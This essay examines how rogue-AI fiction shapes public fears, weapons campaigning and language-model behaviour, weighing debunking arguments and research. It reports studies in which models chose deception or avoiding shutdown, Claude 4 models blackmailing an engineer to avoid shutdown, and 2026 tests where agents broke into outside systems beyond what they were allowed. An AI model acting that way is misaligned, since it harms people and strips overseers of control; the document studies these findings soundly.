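Stories may also affect what people can imagine, even if they don't believe them. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) draws on interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 45 didn't like science fiction. Half gave interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and half between October 2024 and February 2025.

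The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future involving AI and robots, and a very good one, without worrying about how likely they were. Separately, they asked what the student expected. This let Vicsek and Pinter distinguish being able to picture a robot war from believing one is coming.

The students easily imagined bad futures. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and others mentioned *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. About a third of them used a title or a similar reference in place of a description. When asked about a distant negative future, one student just said, "Like the Matrix!"

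Students described good futures more briefly and vaguely. They hoped for better health care and schools, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes, and some of these futures were hardly different from the present. The few students who named a hopeful example from science fiction chose *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. The first is about a war, in the second the rich have left the poor behind on a ruined Earth, and the third ends with the machines leaving.

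Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They don't measure its size, but more than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about, while a smaller group chose the good one. Some of that smaller group may have been expressing a hope. One student said the positive future was easier to imagine partly because he wanted it to happen.

Most students didn't believe the films they cited. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. The rest generally thought it exaggerated something true, and they put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so one-sided.

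Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked. Eight said that it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it anyway. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," said one student. The plot evidently spreads through jokes, pictures and conversation as well as films, which makes it hard to find an unexposed comparison group.

Vicsek and Pinter propose that science fiction supplies ready-made plots for bad futures and hardly any for good ones. This is plausible, but the interviews can't confirm it because they covered only AI. People may find disaster easier to describe than contentment on any subject. One student thought a future in which everyone is happy offers less of a story, which would explain the films as well as the interview answers. Interviewers could test this by asking the same people about good and bad futures for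 medicine or farming. If bad futures were easier to describe there by the same margin, rogue-AI stories would have little to do with the difference.

The two sets of interviews provide a little more evidence. Students in the later group had used ChatGPT and similar programs, relied less on films, and talked more about jobs, misinformation and fairness. Yet many still struggled to imagine the future. If films alone were limiting their imaginations, one might expect other sources of ideas to have helped more.

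Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who can picture only the futures they want to avoid will find it hard to have a political argument about which future they want. They also suggest that real problems may be easier to dismiss when they sound like the plot of a film. The study doesn't test either claim, and its 60 students in one city can't represent the public. But the second claim suggests that a famous story about rogue AI could make some people take the danger less seriously, an effect that surveys of fear would miss.

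### The campaign against killer robots

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty banning these weapons, has a name that brings films to mind, and supporters of the weapons accuse campaigners of frightening the public with fiction. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and describe the results on Good Authority, a website about politics.

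They varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also varied whether people gave their opinions before or after saying which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. If films were behind the opposition, a reminder of them should have made people more hostile to the weapons. Overall, neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect.

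The exception was people who had seen a great deal of science fiction. They opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, especially if they were asked about films first. Young and Carpenter conclude that fiction affects a small group of fans but not the wider public, whose opposition they attribute to legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. Only a few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words.

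The conclusion about reminders is sound, but reminders can't reveal much about any earlier effect the films had. If everyone had learned to distrust armed machines from *The Terminator* as a teenager, people would oppose the weapons equally strongly whether or not somebody mentioned the film first. The link between heavy viewing and opposition is again a correlation, and it is more likely to be a fluke because it appears in only one part of the sample. In the four-country survey by Bode and colleagues, people leaned towards a negative view of AI in weapons and mostly supported regulation, which is some sign that the opposition doesn't depend on American culture.

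Films might still have influenced the campaigners, even if they hardly moved the public. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners and watched them at important events. Campaigners certainly used films. In February 2014 the campaign's website published a post by Mary Wareham called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", and that May she wrote another for Human Rights Watch called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

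Campaigners can use a film to attract attention without having joined the cause because of it. Commentators who see a Terminator on a placard easily confuse the two. Interviews are a good way to tell them apart, since campaigners can explain how they came to the issue and what they object to. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Seven Hungarian students denied that science fiction had affected them, but referred to it before or after doing so. Campaigners also have a reason to play down films when their opponents accuse them of scaremongering. Interviews can therefore show that campaigners have reasons of their own, but they can't rule out that films made those reasons feel more urgent.

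### When AI models learn from the stories

Language models also learn from stories about AI, because their training text includes novels, film summaries and arguments about Skynet. A model learns to predict how a text will continue. If many of the texts about AI describe machines that deceive people, a model whose prompt begins by saying that it is an AI becomes more likely to continue with deceit. Researchers can test the effect of these stories by training identical models on different ones, an experiment that is impossible with people.

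Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and of evil nonhuman minds such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text with about 1% invented documents mixed in, which showed AIs in difficult situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The models then answered questions that offered a choice between a good action and a bad one, such as deceiving their makers or avoiding being shut down. Some questions matched the situations in the invented documents, and others came from textbook material that the documents didn't cover.

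| Training text | Bad choices, matching questions | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of hostile AIs made the model slightly worse on the matching questions and no worse on the others. Even 51% is about chance, since each question had two answers. Removing the existing discussion of AI helped more than adding hostile examples hurt, which suggests that ordinary web text already contains enough bad examples to affect the model. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect.

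The effect of the hostile text also didn't last in the main experiment. After the further training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Some other ways of adding the hostile documents did cause a lasting increase in bad choices. The good examples still helped after the further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

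These results don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the invented documents included research papers, news reports and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film plots. Choosing an answer from a list is also very different from what a model does when it has real tasks and tools.

The company Anthropic came closer to testing fiction, with stories about AIs that behave well. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes used blackmail in invented scenarios where an engineer was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that the models treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In support of this, a model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

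Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on fictional stories in which an AI follows the principles that Anthropic has written for Claude. Misbehaviour in the tests fell significantly, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set of documents, which combined such stories with explanations of the principles, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Training a model instead to give people thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in the tests to about zero, with far less text.

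They think the models probably picked up their bad expectations from science fiction, but their experiments added positive stories without removing the negative ones, so this is still a guess. The results of Tice and colleagues make it more plausible, since removing discussion of AI helped, but their filter removed news and technical writing as well as science fiction.

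## Is the fear widespread because it is a good story or because it is well founded?

Many people know the idea of a rebellious AI from films, and language models may have picked it up from fiction too. Some critics argue that these origins are a reason to take the fear less seriously. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, an attempt to discredit a belief by explaining how people came to hold it rather than by showing that it is false.

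### What the argument can prove

Applied to AI, the argument has three steps:

1. The fear that AI will turn on humanity spread mainly because it makes a vivid story.
2. A story can be just as vivid when the danger is tiny, so vividness is no evidence of danger.
3. The fear therefore deserves less weight than its popularity suggests.

One of the scholars Chubb and two colleagues interviewed said that books on superintelligence, meaning AI far cleverer than people, tell wonderful stories that make the subject easy to talk about. But the scholar added that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

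Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is a grave danger, then learns that most people fear it. If the fear would spread 90% of the time when the danger is real and 45% of the time when it isn't, the news should raise the estimate to about 18% (0.09 ÷ [0.09 + 0.405]). But if the story is so good that the fear would spread 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, the estimate should stay at 10%.

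The critic's argument then cancels the eight-point rise but gives no reason to lower the estimate below 10%. Similarly, if a fire alarm rings every day at noon, hearing it at noon is no reason to leave the building, but anyone who smells smoke should still get out. To show that people worry too much about AI, a critic also needs an estimate of the danger itself.

The claim that vivid rogue-AI stories make people fear AI also needs evidence. In an American survey, Brewer and colleagues found almost no link between watching science fiction and opposing AI.

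### Skynet and the Siberian tiger

The most developed version of the argument comes from Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. They borrow the word "charisma" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for the quality that makes people treat a leader as superhuman. Conservationists similarly call some species charismatic. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. In the same way, they argue, Skynet draws far more concern as an extinction threat than climate change does.

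Charisma matters because people have what the psychologist Elke Weber calls a "finite pool of worry". Unless their total worry grows, people who worry more about Skynet will worry less about the climate, the jobs that AI replaces and the electricity it uses.

Agar and Vilaça distinguish two causes of growing worry about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, and an extrinsic cause is anything else, such as a well-made film. Their example is *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a fungus infects people and wrecks civilisation. It made viewers wonder about fungi but gave them no evidence, and no species in the real group of fungi it depicts infects mammals. A scientific paper documenting infections in mice would be a good reason to worry more. They count ChatGPT's abilities as an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more about AI, but suspect that extrinsic causes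 explain the rest of the recent increase. They call this a conjecture and don't try to measure it.

They also say that they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without an estimate, they can argue that films increase worry, but not that people now worry too much. They accept that *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) may have brought worry about the climate closer to the right level, even though it shows an ice age arriving abruptly, which climate scientists don't expect. *The Terminator* could likewise have brought worry about AI closer to the right level.

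Agar and Vilaça compare the problem to holiday insurance. A film about tourists abducted by terrorists might persuade a traveller to pay for a rescue team of mercenaries, even though lost luggage and illness are far more likely. They recommend "imagination insurance", which means collecting as many ideas as possible from people all over the world about how humanity might end before deciding which deserve attention. The advice is sensible, but the comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because an insurer can look up how many tourists terrorists have abducted, while nobody has such figures for superintelligence.

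### Does one worry crowd out another?

If people can worry about only so much, talk of extinction should make them care less about the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

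The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, readers also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms, though this effect was weaker in the third. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, even after reading about extinction.

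One result suggested that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference on the edge of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third study found no such drop.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't use up a person's worry about AI. But the participants didn't read such headlines for years, and the results reported here don't cover the trade-off with climate change that concerns Agar and Vilaça. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that institutions may behave differently from individuals. A regulator has a fixed number of staff, so it may have to neglect one problem to work on another even if the public worries about both.

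Critics who claim that talk of extinction has distracted people from AI's present harms have more to prove than they usually admit. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that they must show both that such talk caused something, such as the rush of investment in AI, and that this then drew attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed alarmed people. The paper concedes that talk of extinction could distract people if it were very abstract, dealt only with systems that don't exist yet and played down current harms.

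### Other ways to debunk the fear

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in a British newspaper that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. Popular Science pointed out that the article announced no new discovery and coincided with the release of *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays a researcher who becomes a dangerous AI. It concluded that the film had prompted the warning and that science fiction can trick even geniuses. It also objected to citing Skynet, a fictional AI, in a debate about automation.

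A film's release can explain why a newspaper printed a warning about AI that week, but not why the writer believed it. Hawking also had co-authors, including Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher whose knowledge of the field did not come from films. Part of the case against Skynet has also weakened, because people now talk to general-purpose AI systems every day. The roboticist and novelist Daniel H. Wilson had told Popular Science that a walking, talking, general-purpose AI was "very fanciful" and more than any problem required.

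The psychologist Steven Pinker and the writer Ted Chiang trace the fear to the people who hold it. Pinker argues that they confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because evolution happened to give humans both. Chiang argues that technology executives imagine a superintelligence pursuing its goal whatever the consequences because their own companies behave that way. Pinker's point is a good answer to Asimov's Susan Calvin, who thought all normal life resents domination, but a weaker answer to the worry that a machine might resist shutdown only because it has a task to finish. Chiang's explanation could even support the fear, since companies like these choose the goals of many AI systems.

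Other critics worry about the laws that frightened people might pass. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) complains that gloomy science fiction makes heavy regulation based on hypothetical worst cases more likely. Legal critics add that a pause in AI development could be hard to lift, because people tend to keep existing arrangements, and that licences could hold back innovation and competition. These may be good objections to a pause or a licence, but they would be just as good if there were no films about AI, so the claim about science fiction adds little to them.

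### Warnings that did not come from films

Some people arrived at this fear before there were any films about it. *Darwin Among the Machines* (Butler, 1863) was a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Samuel Butler, an English writer, started from the theory of evolution, which Charles Darwin had published four years earlier, and treated machines as a new kind of life that was developing far faster than plants or animals. He compared the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century with the pocket watch. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

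Butler expected the machines to be kind, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He still called for "war to the death" against every machine, and said that if this was impossible, people were already slaves. The letter is playful, and no machine in it revolts. People lose control by coming to depend on machines, as they do in Forster's "The Machine Stops".

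In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing told BBC radio listeners that a machine able to think might think better than people do. Even if people kept it under control, perhaps by cutting the power at the right moments, he thought they should feel humbled as a species. In another talk from about that time, he imagined machines that never died and sharpened their wits by talking to each other, and he thought people should expect them to take over eventually. Historians still disagree about how serious he was.

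The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made a much fuller argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began with a real program that played draughts. It reviewed its past games and changed how much weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces, based on what had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. So a machine can do things that its maker didn't put into it and can't foresee.

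Speed makes this dangerous because a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it is doing so, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop. Wiener also argued that a machine may be given the wrong goal. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with bottles nobody wants before anyone thinks of stopping it. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules might win on points and destroy the country it was defending. He wrote that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started should be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

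Turing and Wiener both referred to fiction. Turing mentioned *Erewhon* (1872), the novel in which Butler developed his idea. Wiener used the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who can't stop an enchanted broom from fetching water, and "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener used these stories as illustrations, not evidence, and anyone can check his reasoning about the draughts program and the bottle factory without knowing them. His example is a good reason to think that the fear can rest on an argument, but we can't infer much from it about most people who share the fear, because they have probably seen *The Terminator* and not read Wiener.

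### Machines that don't hate anyone

In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) argues that debunkers often attack the wrong target. Eden says nearly all careful writers on superintelligence reject the idea of a robot uprising and worry about machines that are indifferent rather than malicious. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, ruins its owner without malice. Critics who attack the plots of films therefore do not address this concern.

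The gap between the films and the research is smaller than Eden suggests. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Skynet doesn't hate people either and attacks only to protect itself. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that machines with very different goals may take some of the same steps, such as preventing their own shutdown.

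skluug thinks that the fear and the story have the same two sources: people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. If so, the plot is popular partly because the danger is easy to grasp. This is a reasonable guess about why audiences accept the plot, but audiences also accept the time travel in *The Terminator*, so their acceptance is weak evidence of a real danger.

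### How fiction can hide a danger

Fiction can also make a danger look silly, though the debunking argument assumes that it makes people more afraid. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom skluug quotes, believes that films have damaged work on AI risk, because people who hear about it picture gun-carrying robots and a time traveller and dismiss the subject. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, found that some journalists use the name Skynet to make AI sound terrifying, while others use it to mock people who have fallen for the hype.

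Some evidence suggests that extinction is a poor way to get people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to stir them to action, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, who want the public to press for regulation, suggest this is partly because films lead people to associate an AI takeover with "superhero villains". They also mention other possible causes, such as a reluctance to think about death, and the message test doesn't separate these from the effect of films.

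Films have also drawn attention to real dangers. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug also quotes, describes how efforts to watch for dangerous asteroids won lasting support from both American parties at about the time that a comet struck Jupiter and two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, caught the public's attention. Ord doesn't claim that the films did this alone. But the popularity of films about asteroids is no reason to think asteroids are harmless. Goode argues that subjects as technical as AI need evocative stories to bring people into the debate.

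Stories can also mislead people about which dangers are likely. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named the tendency to find a future more plausible because it would make a good story "good-story bias". LessWrong's *Good-Story Bias* gives the example of a disaster that kills everyone quickly and without warning, which people may underestimate because it would make a dull film. The bias can also make people worry too much about a long war with robots.

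Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, describes a related mistake, generalising from fictional evidence. A novelist picks events because they suit the plot, so even a hundred novels about robots are no evidence of how often robots rebel. Yudkowsky doesn't want people to use *The Terminator* even as a starting point, although it would seem to help his case. Viewers make the same mistake if they expect people to defeat a dangerous AI at the last moment because the heroes of many films do.

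### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Even a critic who succeeds in lowering the estimate of the danger may therefore not have lowered it enough to justify ignoring it. The philosopher Huw Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of extinction as fearmongering.

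Price cites the space shuttle *Challenger* as a warning. It exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who feared that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, but engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a limit of about 1 in 10 million, based on commercial flying.

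In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. That is half a million times Price's limit. Even if science fiction had inflated the researchers' answers a hundredfold, the remaining 0.05% would still be 5,000 times the limit. Many people who understand the technology evidently share the fear to some degree, although films may have influenced them too and prominent researchers disagree.

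An obvious objection to the principle is that it would forbid almost any project if somebody can imagine a large enough catastrophe. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. That reply works only if the experts' estimates are at least somewhat reliable, and nobody can check them against past cases. The principle gives better grounds for investigating a danger than for choosing a response to it.

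### The plot and the break-ins of 2026

During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems, according to reports by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in August and by Anthropic in September. As in a rogue-AI story, the agents went beyond what their makers had allowed and caused harm, and in METR's case they worked together. But they seem to have been trying to complete their tasks or find out how the test worked, rather than acting out of hatred or trying to conquer people.

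The agents behaved more like Wiener's bottle factory than like Čapek's Radius, who wants to be master over people. The break-ins are also the kind of new evidence that Agar and Vilaça would accept as a reason to worry more, regardless of what anyone thinks of *The Terminator*.
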